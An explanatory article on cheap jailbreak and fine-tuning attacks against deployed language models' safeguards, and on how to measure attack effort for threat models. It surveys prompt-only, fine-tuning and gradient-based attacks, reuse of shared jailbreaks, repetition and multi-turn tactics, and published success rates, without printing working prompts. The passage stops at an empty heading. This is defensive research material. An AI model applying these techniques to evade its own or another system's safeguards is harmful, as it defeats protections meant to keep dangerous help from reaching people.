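# Cheap attacks on the safeguards of deployed language models, and how to weigh them in threat models

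## What is a cheap attack on a deployed model's safeguards?

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that answers questions, writes text and code and, increasingly, carries out tasks on a computer. The training that lets a model help a chemistry student or a network administrator also gives it knowledge that could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer system. Companies that offer models to the public therefore add safeguards, which are measures to stop a deployed model from giving harmful help.

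A cheap attack on a deployed model's safeguards is one that takes little money, time or skill and no special access. Some attacks are just a request typed into an ordinary chat window. Others need a small amount of extra training, or a mathematical search that only someone with a copy of the model, computing power and some expertise can run. The definition is complicated by the fact that an attack can take a lot of money, time or skill to find but almost none to reuse.

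### What deployment adds to a model

A bare model is a file of numbers, called weights, and the code to run it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer might argue that its safeguards are good enough. The paper starts with an assistant that answers every request, then adds layers of safeguards.

The innermost layer is trained refusal, which is further training that makes the model decline certain requests. The next layer consists of safety classifiers, separate automated systems that look for dangerous content. One reads each request before it reaches the model, and another reads the request and the answer together before the user sees the answer. Both block what they catch and log the incident. The account rules add another layer. The developer checks identities, so a banned user has difficulty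 opening a new account, and it responds to repeated suspicious requests with a suspension, a warning and then a ban. In the worst cases, a human reviews the log and reports the user to the authorities. The developer also pays for reports of working attacks and retrains its systems every 24 hours on any attacks that have been found.

Real deployments look broadly similar. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners in cyber defence. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that its staff can study attacks afterwards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. OpenAI's safeguards depend partly on the user. Its *Safety overview* (2026)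 for GPT-6 Astra describes training the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

An attacker who gets past trained refusal may still be caught by a classifier, and one who gets past both may still lose the account. But only trained refusal is part of the weights. Classifiers and account checks normally run on the developer's own servers, so they don't come with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, and that the use of open-weight models is harder to monitor. Once the weights are public, developers also cannot recall them or make users install a fix.

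### Three classes of attack

People usually call a successful trick of this kind a "jailbreak", but they use the word loosely. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, covers both adversarial prompts and changes to a model's weights. The US standards institute NIST (2025) limits the term to attacks that a user makes through the prompt. The narrower usage is better for judging what an attack requires, because writing a prompt and retraining a model take very different resources. Here, a jailbreak means an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block.

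Three classes of attack differ in what the attacker must have. A prompt-only attack uses only ordinary inputs, without training the model or accessing its internals. A fine-tuning attack weakens the safeguards by training the model further on a small set of examples. A gradient-based attack uses a computer to search for an input that defeats the safeguards, guided by the model's internal derivatives. These derivatives measure how much a small change in each part of the input would raise or lower the probability of a given answer, so the computer can improve the input step by step, where a person would have to guess. Calculating them exactly requires the model's weights.

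A prompt-only attack uses wording that gets a model to comply with a request its safeguards are meant to block. A fine-tuning attack uses training access offered by the provider to teach the model to comply with such requests. A gradient-based attack requires an exact copy of the model, which a hosted service does not offer, and tools to measure how much each token in the prompt moves the model towards complying.

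| Class of attack | What the attacker must have | Access that allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | A way to send the model inputs and read its answers | Any, from a chat application upwards |
| Fine-tuning | A small set of examples and a way to train the model on them | A developer's hosted fine-tuning service, or downloaded weights |
| Gradient-based | Weights, computing power and the expertise to run the search | Downloaded weights, of the target or of a similar model |

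Specialists usually sort attacks by a different scale, the attacker's access to the model, but fine-tuning fits it badly. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on prompt security, distinguishes black-box access (inputs and outputs only), grey-box access (some extra signals, such as word probabilities) and white-box access (weights, architecture and gradients). It classes malicious fine-tuning as a white-box attack, yet some companies sell fine-tuning as a service to customers who supply examples and never see the weights. NIST separates control over a model from knowledge of it, and counts both public fine-tuning services and open weights as ways to get control. That seems the better scheme for judging who can carry out an attack.

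"Prompt-only" describes the means an attacker uses, but it indicates little about how much effort the attack takes. One person may stumble on a working prompt within an hour, while another runs software that tries variations for weeks, guided only by the model's answers. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, automated its attacks for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which compares the safeguards on four leading models. Its toolkit recombined the building blocks of known jailbreaks and sent several hundred thousand prompts, all of them ordinary inputs.

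### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

Jailbreaks also differ in how much they unlock. A universal jailbreak can be reused for most harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or cybersecurity. A narrow, or "fine-grained", jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour and little else.

A jailbreak's breadth matters because serious harm usually takes many steps. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who works on safeguards at the UK AI Security Institute, describes a universal jailbreak as a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information through a process that needs many exchanges with the model. He contrasts this with getting the model to produce something toxic once, and the attack times he reports for his team are for universal jailbreaks. Somebody with only a narrow jailbreak has to find another one at the next blocked step, and every failed attempt gives the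 developer a chance to notice.

Some bypasses unlock nothing dangerous. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones. A minor jailbreak only gets past the blocks in that margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one behaviour that the company really wants to block, and Anthropic usually rates these as low to moderate in severity. I would not rely too heavily on breadth alone, though.

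A single output can be dangerous by itself. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, published after it restored access to Fable 5, allows a higher rating for a narrow technique that reveals, for example, a new and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software.

Researchers also define "universal" differently. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Clymer and colleagues require a method that turns any question into an input that gets the same response as unrestricted access would. A jailbreak that works on four requests in five meets only the first definition, so a report that testers found no universal jailbreak means little without the definition they used. A universal jailbreak need not work on every model. NIST calls attacks that carry over from one model to another "transferable".

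### Finding an attack and reusing it

Discovery cost is the time, money and skill needed to find a working attack for the first time. Reuse cost is what it takes to apply an attack that somebody else has found. Evaluators of smartcards, the chips in bank cards and passports, have used this distinction for years. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a European certification document, splits every attack into "identification" and "exploitation". Identification covers the effort of creating the attack and showing that it works, and ends in a step-by-step script. Exploitation covers the effort a different attacker needs to repeat the attack on another card with that script.

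Evaluators give each phase points, with more for a harder attack, and add them up. Work that takes between a day and a week earns two points in identification and four in exploitation, while work that takes more than a month earns five and eight. It makes sense to weight exploitation more heavily, because only the first attacker has to discover the attack, but everyone who follows has to do the work of reusing it. Evaluators using this method assume that the first attacker shares everything. ENISA calls this a worst case, because rival criminal groups may well keep their scripts to themselves.

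The same split between developing an attack and reusing it applies to all three classes of attack on language models. A universal prompt-only jailbreak may take an expert weeks to find, but reusing it can be as easy as pasting text. Someone who removes the safeguards from an open-weight model can post the altered copy online, and others then need only download and run it. Even a gradient-based attack may produce a string of text that anyone can send without expertise. NIST points out that such strings can transfer between models, so an attacker may search on an open-weight model and use the result against a closed one.

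Reusing an attack takes little effort only while the attack still works. If a developer patches its classifiers to block it, the next attacker has to find a new one. Quick patching therefore matters a lot for a hosted model, but it can do little for copies of an open-weight model.

Published measurements often mix the effort of finding an attack with the effort of reusing one. Davies reports that his team needed about ten minutes to break one model and over seven hours to break another released six months later. The team spent the ten minutes on a public attack it already knew, so that figure mostly measures reuse. The dollar figures in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimate the cost of finding a jailbreak with FAR.AI's tools. Anthropic's draft scale draws a slightly different distinction. It scores "discoverability", how easily an attacker can obtain the technique, separately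 from "ease of weaponization", the effort of turning a known technique into a working attack. A jailbreak that took months to find gets the top score for discoverability once it is public.

### Two meanings of "dual-use"

A dual-use capability serves both defence and attack. Finding software flaws is the standard example, since defenders do it to fix the flaws and attackers do it to exploit them. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups: prohibited uses (such as building ransomware), high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. For much of the high-risk group, which includes the testing that security firms do for their clients, whether the work is legitimate or criminal depends on who is doing it and with what authorisation. A classifier that is given only text often cannot distinguish the two, so the developer has to block some honest work or let some dishonest work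 through. Anthropic chose to block more of the honest work on Fable 5.

Research on jailbreaks can also be dual-use, because a description of a working jailbreak can help attackers as well as the developer who needs to fix it. The research can have defensive value even when the output it elicits has little. For example, help with ransomware does little for defenders, but the developer needs to know that a model can be jailbroken into giving it. FAR.AI withheld some attacks when it launched its leaderboard. Anthropic notes that practitioners in ordinary software security have long believed that responsible disclosure of flaws helps defenders more than attackers. This may not be true of jailbreaks, particularly where nobody can patch the model.

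### Why a threat model needs an estimate of effort

A threat model turns a broad worry, such as cybercrime, into an explicit account of who might attack, their aims and means, the route they would take, and the harm that would follow. Clymer and colleagues build theirs around a "novice", an individual with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. They count a project as a misuse attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. A state intelligence service would need a different model, because it might take only an afternoon to get past a barrier that stops the novice.

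A defender learns little by asking only whether an attack exists. Davies reports that his team has jailbroken every model it tried to test. Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 at the end of June 2026, but it expected someone to find one eventually and doubted that any developer could achieve perfect resistance. If every model can be broken, it is more useful to ask how much work an attack takes and whether the people in the threat model would do that work. Clymer and colleagues compare the time a user would spend evading the safeguards with the time the model's help would save. If evasion takes longer than the help saves, the safeguards may deter misuse even though they can be broken.

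That comparison can be too optimistic if the estimate uses the discovery cost when most attackers would face only the reuse cost. It can also be too optimistic because attackers can switch models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's comparison, warns that people stopped by one model's safeguards could look for another model that will help them. If they do, strong safeguards on one product protect the public less than a test of that product would suggest, at least where a product with weaker safeguards can give similar help.

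In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning of a simple bypass, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. The company considered the bypass too narrow to justify these measures. The dispute raises the more general question of how much weight to give attacks that almost anyone can carry out, compared with attacks that only a few people can mount. The number of possible attackers is a reason to give cheap attacks a lot of weight. But a cheap attack may unlock only what a weaker model or a search engine would have provided anyway, and a person who can paste a prompt may lack the skill to use the answer.

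## Why do prompts and small fine-tunes put misuse within more people's reach than gradient-based attacks?

Anyone with an internet connection can attempt a prompt-only attack. A fine-tuning attack also requires examples and training access, and a gradient-based attack requires weights, computing power and expertise. Each requirement reduces the number of people who could develop an attack themselves, but has much less effect on the number who could copy a finished one. How much more accessible prompts and small fine-tunes are than gradient-based attacks therefore depends partly on whether attackers share what they find.

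### What each class requires

The table compares the three classes for somebody who has to find a working attack alone.

| | Prompt-only | Fine-tuning | Gradient-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | A chat window or developer interface | A hosted fine-tuning service, or downloaded weights | Downloaded weights, of the target or a similar model |
| Skill | Little against weak safeguards, a lot against strong ones | Enough to assemble examples and start a training run | Enough to run and adjust research code |
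| Computing power | Almost none for handwritten prompts, more for automated search | The provider's on a hosted service, otherwise a graphics processor (GPU) | At least one GPU |
| Time | Minutes to weeks | Preparing the examples, then a training run | Minutes to many hours per search, even on small models |
| Transfer to other models | Often fair, but uneven | None, because the training changes only one model | Fair within a model family, poor outside it |
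| Visibility to the provider | Every attempt on a hosted model | The examples, on a hosted service; nothing on downloaded weights | Nothing until the attacker uses the result on a hosted model |

The classes of attack differ most clearly in the access they require. *SoK* lists 34 published methods of attacking a model through its input, and only six require the target's weights. For the other 28, an attacker sends inputs and reads the answers, though three also need a second model to stand in for the target.

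Attacks vary widely in how much computing they need. *SoK* reports the computing used by 13 attacks on an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights. The least demanding attack used about 900 tokens (the words and word fragments that models read and write) and took 15 seconds, while the most demanding used 444,000 tokens and took 11 minutes. The survey's text describes the most demanding attack as gradient-based, but its table lists it as needing only queries and a stand-in model. The 500-fold gap in tokens may therefore have more to do with how much searching an attack does than with whether it uses gradients. Even with the extra searching, the most demanding attack did not work reliably across models. It succeeded on more than 90% of requests to six of the ten models in the survey, but on 5% or less with the other four, all of them closed.

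The skill these attacks require is harder to measure. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a non-expert could use known jailbreaks. When software chose among 70 of them, the success rate averaged 97% across 15 open-weight models. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) left the whole conversation to AI. They told four reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, to talk nine other models into giving harmful help. For 68 of 70 harmful requests, at least one pairing of attacker and target produced an answer with the highest harm score. Results varied widely by target, though. Claude 4 Sonnet gave such answers to about 3% of the requests and DeepSeek-V3 to 90%.

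Expertise still helps a great deal when known techniques can break a model's safeguards. For the *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI tested 1,000 random combinations of known techniques on Grok 4.5, and 63 were universal jailbreaks in at least one domain. When an experienced tester chose 500 combinations, 385 of them met the same standard. Neither approach found any universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A novice can therefore get through weak safeguards by trying known techniques at random. Strong safeguards can stop even an expert who relies on fixed, familiar techniques.

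A novice who tries every jailbreak also gives the provider many chances to notice. Shukla and colleagues calculate that testing about 100 jailbreaks on 1,000 requests would take about 100,000 queries. A gradient-based search on a downloaded model sends the provider no queries, but the provider may still detect the finished string when the attacker uses it. Hagendorff and colleagues point out that automatically generated strings are often meaningless, so a filter that measures how improbable a text is can detect them easily.

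### What has changed since 2023

In 2023, researchers published a gradient-based method that automatically produced jailbreaks for open-weight models, and some of these jailbreaks also worked on closed models. Other researchers built on the method, hoping to repeat the success of gradient-based attacks on image classifiers.

Gradient-based attacks on language models have had disappointing results so far. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe existing automated attacks as slow, expensive and routinely worse than expert humans, and consider the gradient-based ones unreliable. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a successful gradient-based attack on an open-weight model with 20 billion parameters, but also that larger models resisted better than smaller ones.

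*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared a gradient-based search with one that only sends queries. It studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads, so its figures may not carry over exactly to jailbreaks. On a small open-weight model, the query-only search succeeded about 45% of the time and the gradient-based search about 24%. The query-only search took 0.6 hours per run, and the gradient-based search took 1.5. When an attack had to work across many tasks, the query-only search took 2.4 hours and the gradient-based search took 22.

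Hofer and colleagues then replaced the gradient with random guesses, and the attack worked at least as well. If that result holds more widely, access to a model's internals helps an attacker less than one would expect, and people without it are at little disadvantage.

AI can now also do some of the skilled work that gradient-based attacks require. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised algorithms for attacking models with accessible weights, and these outperformed more than 30 existing algorithms. Lack of expertise may soon be less of a barrier to these attacks than lack of access to the weights.

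### Counting effort in computing operations

Comparisons like these mix hours, tokens and success rates. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers under attack, after a fixed number of attempts. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) object in *Risk Under Pressure* that this treats all attempts as taking equal effort. If one model complies at the first attempt and another at the tenth, both score 100%, although the second took ten times as much work. Cryptographers have long used a "work factor", the amount of computation needed to break a system, and the paper applies the same idea to language models.

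Ehghaghi and colleagues measure an attack's computation in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. A model with N parameters takes about 2 × N × L operations to process L tokens, so a 250-token answer from a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 3.5 trillion. Calculating gradients takes roughly twice as many operations as this forward calculation. Ehghaghi and colleagues prefer operations to seconds because the time an attack takes depends on the hardware and on how efficiently the software uses it. They can also add up the operations in different parts of an attack, such as gradient calculations and calls to a helper model, and convert the total into energy, GPU hours or dollars for a given machine.

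The study compared three attacks. The template attack puts the request into ready-made wordings, and the refinement attack uses a helper model to rewrite the request after each failure. Both use only prompts. The gradient-based attack calculates gradients and tries many candidate inputs at every step. Each attack had up to ten steps per request, and after each step a separate judge model classified the answer as harmful or not.

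Ehghaghi and colleagues plot the results as risk-compute curves. For each limit on the number of steps, they plot the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded against the average number of operations used per request. They calculate two figures from each curve. The first is the computing needed to succeed on half the requests, which they set to infinity if the attack doesn't reach that share within its ten steps. The second is average efficiency, the area under the curve divided by the largest amount of computing used, which indicates how much success an attacker gets per operation.

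The ten target models were all open-weight, had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, and came from the Tulu 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. The harmful requests came from two public test sets, HarmBench (200 requests) and JailbreakBench (100). Models ranked almost identically on both, though the sets share some requests. The effect of size shows up best in the Qwen2.5 family, whose HarmBench results give the computing needed to succeed on half the requests, in trillions of operations, and the success rate after ten steps:

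| Parameters | Template attack | Refinement attack | Gradient-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 8.2 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 20.0 (99%) |
| 3 billion | 13.4 (98%) | 33.9 (97%) | 173.7 (81%) |
| 7 billion | 22.8 (94%) | 38.9 (97%) | 399.7 (73%) |

Breaking the largest model with the gradient-based attack took 20 times as much computing as breaking the smallest, but with templates it took only 2.8 times as much. On the largest model, templates worked on 94% of requests and were about 18 times as efficient as the gradient-based attack. A developer who tested a larger model only with the gradient-based attack could mistakenly conclude that size had made it much safer.

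The 2.8 figure needs careful interpretation because the totals include the judge's computation. Ten answers from the smallest model would take at most about 3 trillion operations, so the judge must account for most of the 8.2 trillion. A person who reads the answers doesn't need a judge. Templates therefore take a real attacker even less computation than the study suggests, and the amount probably rises faster with model size, although from a tiny base. Counting the judge's operations doesn't affect the success rates, which barely fell.

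Further training did not reliably help either. The makers of Tulu 3 released the model at several stages of its training. The raw model complied with every request under template attack. After training on example answers, compliance fell to 50% within ten steps, but it rose to 67% after training on people's preferences and to 90% after a final round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The final version, which a developer would normally deploy, was therefore much easier to break than the one trained only on example answers.

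Extra safety training had mixed effects on a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters. Both prompt-only attacks needed somewhat more computing to break the safety-trained model than the ordinary one, but the gradient-based attack succeeded more often, at a rate of 67% compared with 36%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to resist attacks in natural language, while gradient-based search produces text unlike anything in that training.

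The amount of computing an attack needed also depended on what the attacker wanted. On the model with extra safety training, the template attack needed about five times as much computing to succeed on half the harassment requests as on half the cybercrime requests. On JailbreakBench, which uses different categories, the range was about threefold. The paper's likely explanation is that safety training data cover some kinds of harm much more thoroughly than others. The average amount of computing needed to break this model would therefore be the wrong figure for a threat model concerned with cybercrime.

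All of these amounts are small in absolute terms. A gradient-based run over 200 requests took between 3 and 10 hours on one GPU, or one to three minutes per request, while the prompt-only attacks took 9 to 18 seconds. At this scale, the need for weights and skill keeps more people out than the price of computing. Attacking larger models or running longer searches would cost more. Nasr and colleagues note that the 2023 method ran for 500 steps, so ten steps may understate how much computing a gradient-based attack needs and what it can achieve. The study also didn't test hosted systems with safety classifiers and account checks.

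The comparison is biased in favor of prompts because a count of computing operations leaves out the work of inventing the templates. The study thus compares the effort of reusing old prompts with the effort of finding new strings using gradients.

### When attackers share a costly attack

Only the first attacker has to pay for discovery. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a gradient-based search costs $5,000 and produces a string that works for everybody. If 1,000 people use it, discovery costs $5 per person. More generally, if discovery costs D and each of n people spends r to use the result, the average cost per person is D/n + r.

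A worded attack might cost only $20 to discover but require a long conversation each time, worth $60 of the user's time. If pasting the gradient-made string costs $1 each time, the string becomes cheaper per person than the worded attack once 85 people use it. With 1,000 users, the string costs $6 per person, compared with about $60 for the conversation.

If the finder gives the string away, even $5 overestimates the cost for most of these people. The other 999 each pay only the $1, whether the finder spent $5,000 or $50,000.

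Attackers share jailbreaks that others can reuse. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes JailbreakChat, a public website that ran from early 2023 to 2024, where people uploaded reusable jailbreaks and voted on which ones worked. So many jailbreaks now circulate that, according to Shukla and colleagues, many "new" ones are rediscoveries of known techniques. People also share methods for removing a model's refusals through further training. For *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), researchers used several models without their original refusals as automated attackers, including some that had lost them through further training with methods that other researchers had already published.

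Prompt-only attacks can also be expensive to find. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), an automated attack produced universal jailbreaks that got past deployed classifiers with almost no loss of answer quality. FAR.AI left such searches out of its leaderboard because repeatedly querying a live target costs much more than trying fixed prompts.

Other people can reuse a gradient-made string only if it works on the model they want to attack, and often it doesn't. Hofer and colleagues tested prompt injections that had worked on a small Qwen model. The injections succeeded between 22% and 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash was higher, at 7.7% for injections built to work across tasks. In *Risk Under Pressure*, strings from the smallest Qwen2.5 model succeeded on 15% of HarmBench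 requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests to a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters. (The paper's methods section names a different source model, so the exact pairing is uncertain.) After the first few steps, further searching on the source model did not raise the success rate.

Attacks written in natural language generally transfer between models better than gradient-made strings. In experiments on older models, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) found that prompts written by an AI model transferred more readily than gradient-made strings to every target except GPT-3.5. The thesis attributes this to the prompts' meaning, since models that learned from similar text tend to be vulnerable to the same kind of persuasion. The results in *SoK* are more mixed. Its resource-intensive attack had the highest average success rate on other models, at 43%, but kept only about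 half of its original success rate, while a persuasion-based attack kept 90%.

Transfer depends on more than the type of attack. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports that a jailbreak is more likely to transfer when it is strong on its source model and when the two models are similar. Transfer to models with heavy safety training remains unpredictable. An attacker can't count on a jailbreak that works on one product to work on another, but trying it takes very little effort.

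A shared attack can also stop working. If a provider blocks the $5,000 string after 20 people have used it, discovery will have cost $250 per user, and the other 980 people will need another attack. FAR.AI expects exact copies of public prompts to work less well because providers patch the ones that circulate widely, but finds that the underlying technique often still works when reworded. This again favours prompt-only attacks, because a novice can rephrase a jailbreak written in ordinary language, or have an AI model do it, but can't rephrase a meaningless string.

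### Where the class of attack still matters

How many people can use an attack therefore depends less on its class than on how much effort it takes to reuse against the model in question, provided it still works there. A string found with gradients is within many people's reach if it circulates freely and works on a popular product. Fewer people can use a jailbreak written in ordinary language if an expert needs a week to adapt it to each target.

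The class of attack matters more when attackers have to keep finding new attacks. This happens when a provider patches quickly, when every jailbreak is narrow and a project needs many of them, or when people who find attacks keep them secret. Each new attack then requires the access and skill listed in the table, so a person without the model's weights or technical knowledge is limited to prompts and perhaps a hosted fine-tuning service.

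Attack strings found by gradient-based search on other models mostly fail against the best-defended closed models, so defenders of those models have more reason to worry about prompts. If the provider sells fine-tuning, attackers can use that too. An attacker can run a gradient-based search directly on an open-weight model but has little reason to, because the same access allows retraining, and a retrained copy needs no special string in each request.

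## How is attack effort measured, and what do the figures show?

Researchers measure attack effort mainly by how often an attack succeeds, how long an expert takes to find one, or how much money the search costs. The figures vary widely between models. In July 2026, FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for one leading model at an average cost of about $58, while the same search found none for two others. The figures also depend heavily on how the testers searched and what they counted as a success, so results from different tests are hard to compare.

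### Work factor and attack potential

Cryptographers can often estimate a cipher's work factor before anybody attacks it. If guessing the key is the only way to break a cipher, and the key has 128 bits, an attacker has to try about 2^127 keys on average, a 39-digit number. A designer who wants more security can use a longer key.

Nobody can do this calculation for a language model's safeguards, because there are too many ways to word a request and no theory predicts which ones will work. Testers can only report how much effort they put in. If they find a jailbreak, people with the same skills and tools need no more effort than that to break the safeguards, and may need much less. If they find nothing, they learn only that their own method would probably take more effort than they put in.

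The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, treats effort as more than computation. Its evaluators estimate an attack's "attack potential" from five factors:

- the time the attack takes
- the attacker's expertise
- the attacker's knowledge of the target, which may be public or secret
- the window of opportunity, meaning how much access to the target the attack needs and whether the attacker can get it without being noticed
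- the equipment

An attacker can often substitute one factor, such as skill, for another, such as time. An expert with specialised equipment may finish in a day what would take an amateur months, so an attack time means little unless we also know the attacker's skill and tools.

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a similar proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, to grade jailbreaks by how much capability they unlock, how wide their scope is and how easy they are to deploy. The proposal is modelled on the scoring system that security teams use for software flaws. Unlike attack potential, which covers only effort, the Forum's scale combines effort with consequences.

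### Why success rates mislead

The most common figure in research is still the attack success rate. It depends on a judge, normally software, that decides whether any of the answers to a request counts as a success.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested how much this figure depends on the judge. They ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using the same 50 harmful requests each time, and scored the answers with three judges. The simplest judge searched for common refusal phrases and counted any answer without them as a success. The second was a classifier trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers. The third was a larger language model that rated whether each answer refused and how specific and convincing it was.

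| Class of attack | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less widely used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenarios | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation was the most successful of the eight attacks according to the first two judges and the least successful according to the third. The researchers read 50 of one model's translated answers and found that 31 only repeated the request in English. Such answers contain no refusal but are useless to an attacker. The trained classifier counted far more translation attacks as successful than the language model did, but far fewer fictional scenarios, so the judges differed in more than strictness.

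Searching for refusal phrases is likely to work even less well on newer models. OpenAI now trains its models to give the harmless part of an answer instead of refusing outright. A question about making explosives may get a list of licensed pyrotechnicians and a safety lecture, as Adam Gleave, head of FAR.AI, explains in Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. A judge that only checks for refusal phrases would count that as a successful jailbreak.

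The reported success rate depends as much on the number of attempts as on the judge. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. When p is 1%, this chance rises from 1% with one attempt to about 60% with 90, even though the attack has not improved.

Changing the number of attempts can reverse a comparison between two attacks. On one of the three models, Nguyen and colleagues first allowed a rewording attack up to 25 attempts per request and a fictional-scenario attack only one. Rewording had the higher success rate, 64% to 32%. When both had up to five attempts, the fictional-scenario attack had the higher rate, 66% to 16%. For the second test, the researchers also cut the rewording attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole reversal.

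An attacker may get a harmful answer just by repeating a request. One of the models refused all 50 requests when each was asked once. When the researchers asked each request 100 times without changing a word, half of the requests got at least one harmful answer, according to the language-model judge. The figure was 100% with the refusal-phrase judge, and an informal reading by one of the researchers suggested about 42%.

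Plain repetition seems to achieve much less on current hosted models. For the *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI sent each model 360 harmful requests, ten times each, with no jailbreak. Grok 4.5 complied at least once with 15 of the requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol with one each, and Claude Fable 5 with none. These figures may be lower partly because FAR.AI made ten attempts per request rather than 100 and used a stricter judge.

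The work by Nguyen and colleagues doesn't establish which attacks are best. They tested three small models and ran each experiment once, and nobody had checked the language-model judge against human ratings in this setting. They also used the judge model to help construct two of the attacks. But the gap between 96% and 2.7% is large enough to show that a success rate can't be interpreted without a description of the judge.

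Success rates also depend on whether the attacker sends a single message or continues the conversation. In tests by researchers at the networking company Cisco, continuing the conversation raised the success rate from 18% to 73% on Gemini 3 Pro and from 3% to 25% on GPT-5.4, but lowered it by 35 percentage points on Amazon's Nova Lite. A test that uses only single messages could therefore rank these models in the wrong order for an attacker who is willing to send more than one.

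One solution is to fix the number of attempts and report it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports the chance that a model's safeguards break in one attempt. For requests about chemical weapons, the November 2026 figures were 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If each attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would have a 50% chance of success after about 12 attempts on the Google model and 50 on the OpenAI one. The actual number of attempts needed is probably higher, because some requests are much harder to unblock than others, and retrying those adds little to the chance of success. Even so, a persistent attacker can have a good chance of success when the rate for a single attempt is low.

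A low attack success rate may also mean only that a model refuses too much, since a model that refused every request would score zero but be useless. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that tries to correct for this by combining refusals of harmful requests, including under common attacks, with answers to harmless ones.

### Hours of expert time

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its own specialists need to break a model. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. These jailbreaks reliably drew out forbidden information that was roughly as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would give.

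UK AISI's best-known result is that the time needed to develop an attack rose about 40-fold, from ten minutes to over seven hours, between two models released six months apart. Both models were tested on requests about biological misuse. The institute expects that a novice would have needed far longer to develop the second attack.

The two times measure different kinds of work, however, because the expert reused a public attack on the first model but had to invent one for the second. If the first developer had blocked that attack, the expert might have needed an hour or a day instead of ten minutes, but nobody knows how long. The 40-fold increase therefore reflects both a real improvement in safeguards and a known flaw that the first developer had not fixed.

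The result also covers just one pair of models in one of the best-defended domains. Davies reports that his team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Jailbreaking the latest models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to about five hours. Open-weight models took very little time, roughly as long as the less well-defended closed models.

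More capable models were not much harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a standard science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack. UK AISI attributes most of the difference between models to how much effort companies put into their safeguards. A threat model therefore shouldn't assume that the next model will be safer just because it is more capable.

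Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric", and it has at least two weaknesses besides the small number of comparisons. His team keeps developing better attacks, so an hour of its work in 2025 probably achieved more than an hour in 2023, and comparing hours across years will tend to understate how much safeguards have improved. Hours of human work also leave out the cost of computing. An expert might spend an afternoon setting up an automated search that runs for a week, which takes little labour but perhaps a lot of money.

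More recent estimates for the strongest models are longer. In the interview with Cognitive Revolution, Gleave says a determined expert would need weeks to break the best-defended models from OpenAI and Anthropic. FAR.AI also tests every leading open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to break one. His estimate suggests the gap between the best-defended closed models and the open ones has kept growing. It can't be compared with UK AISI's seven hours to calculate a trend, because the two teams use different tools and different standards for a universal jailbreak.

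### The cost of a search

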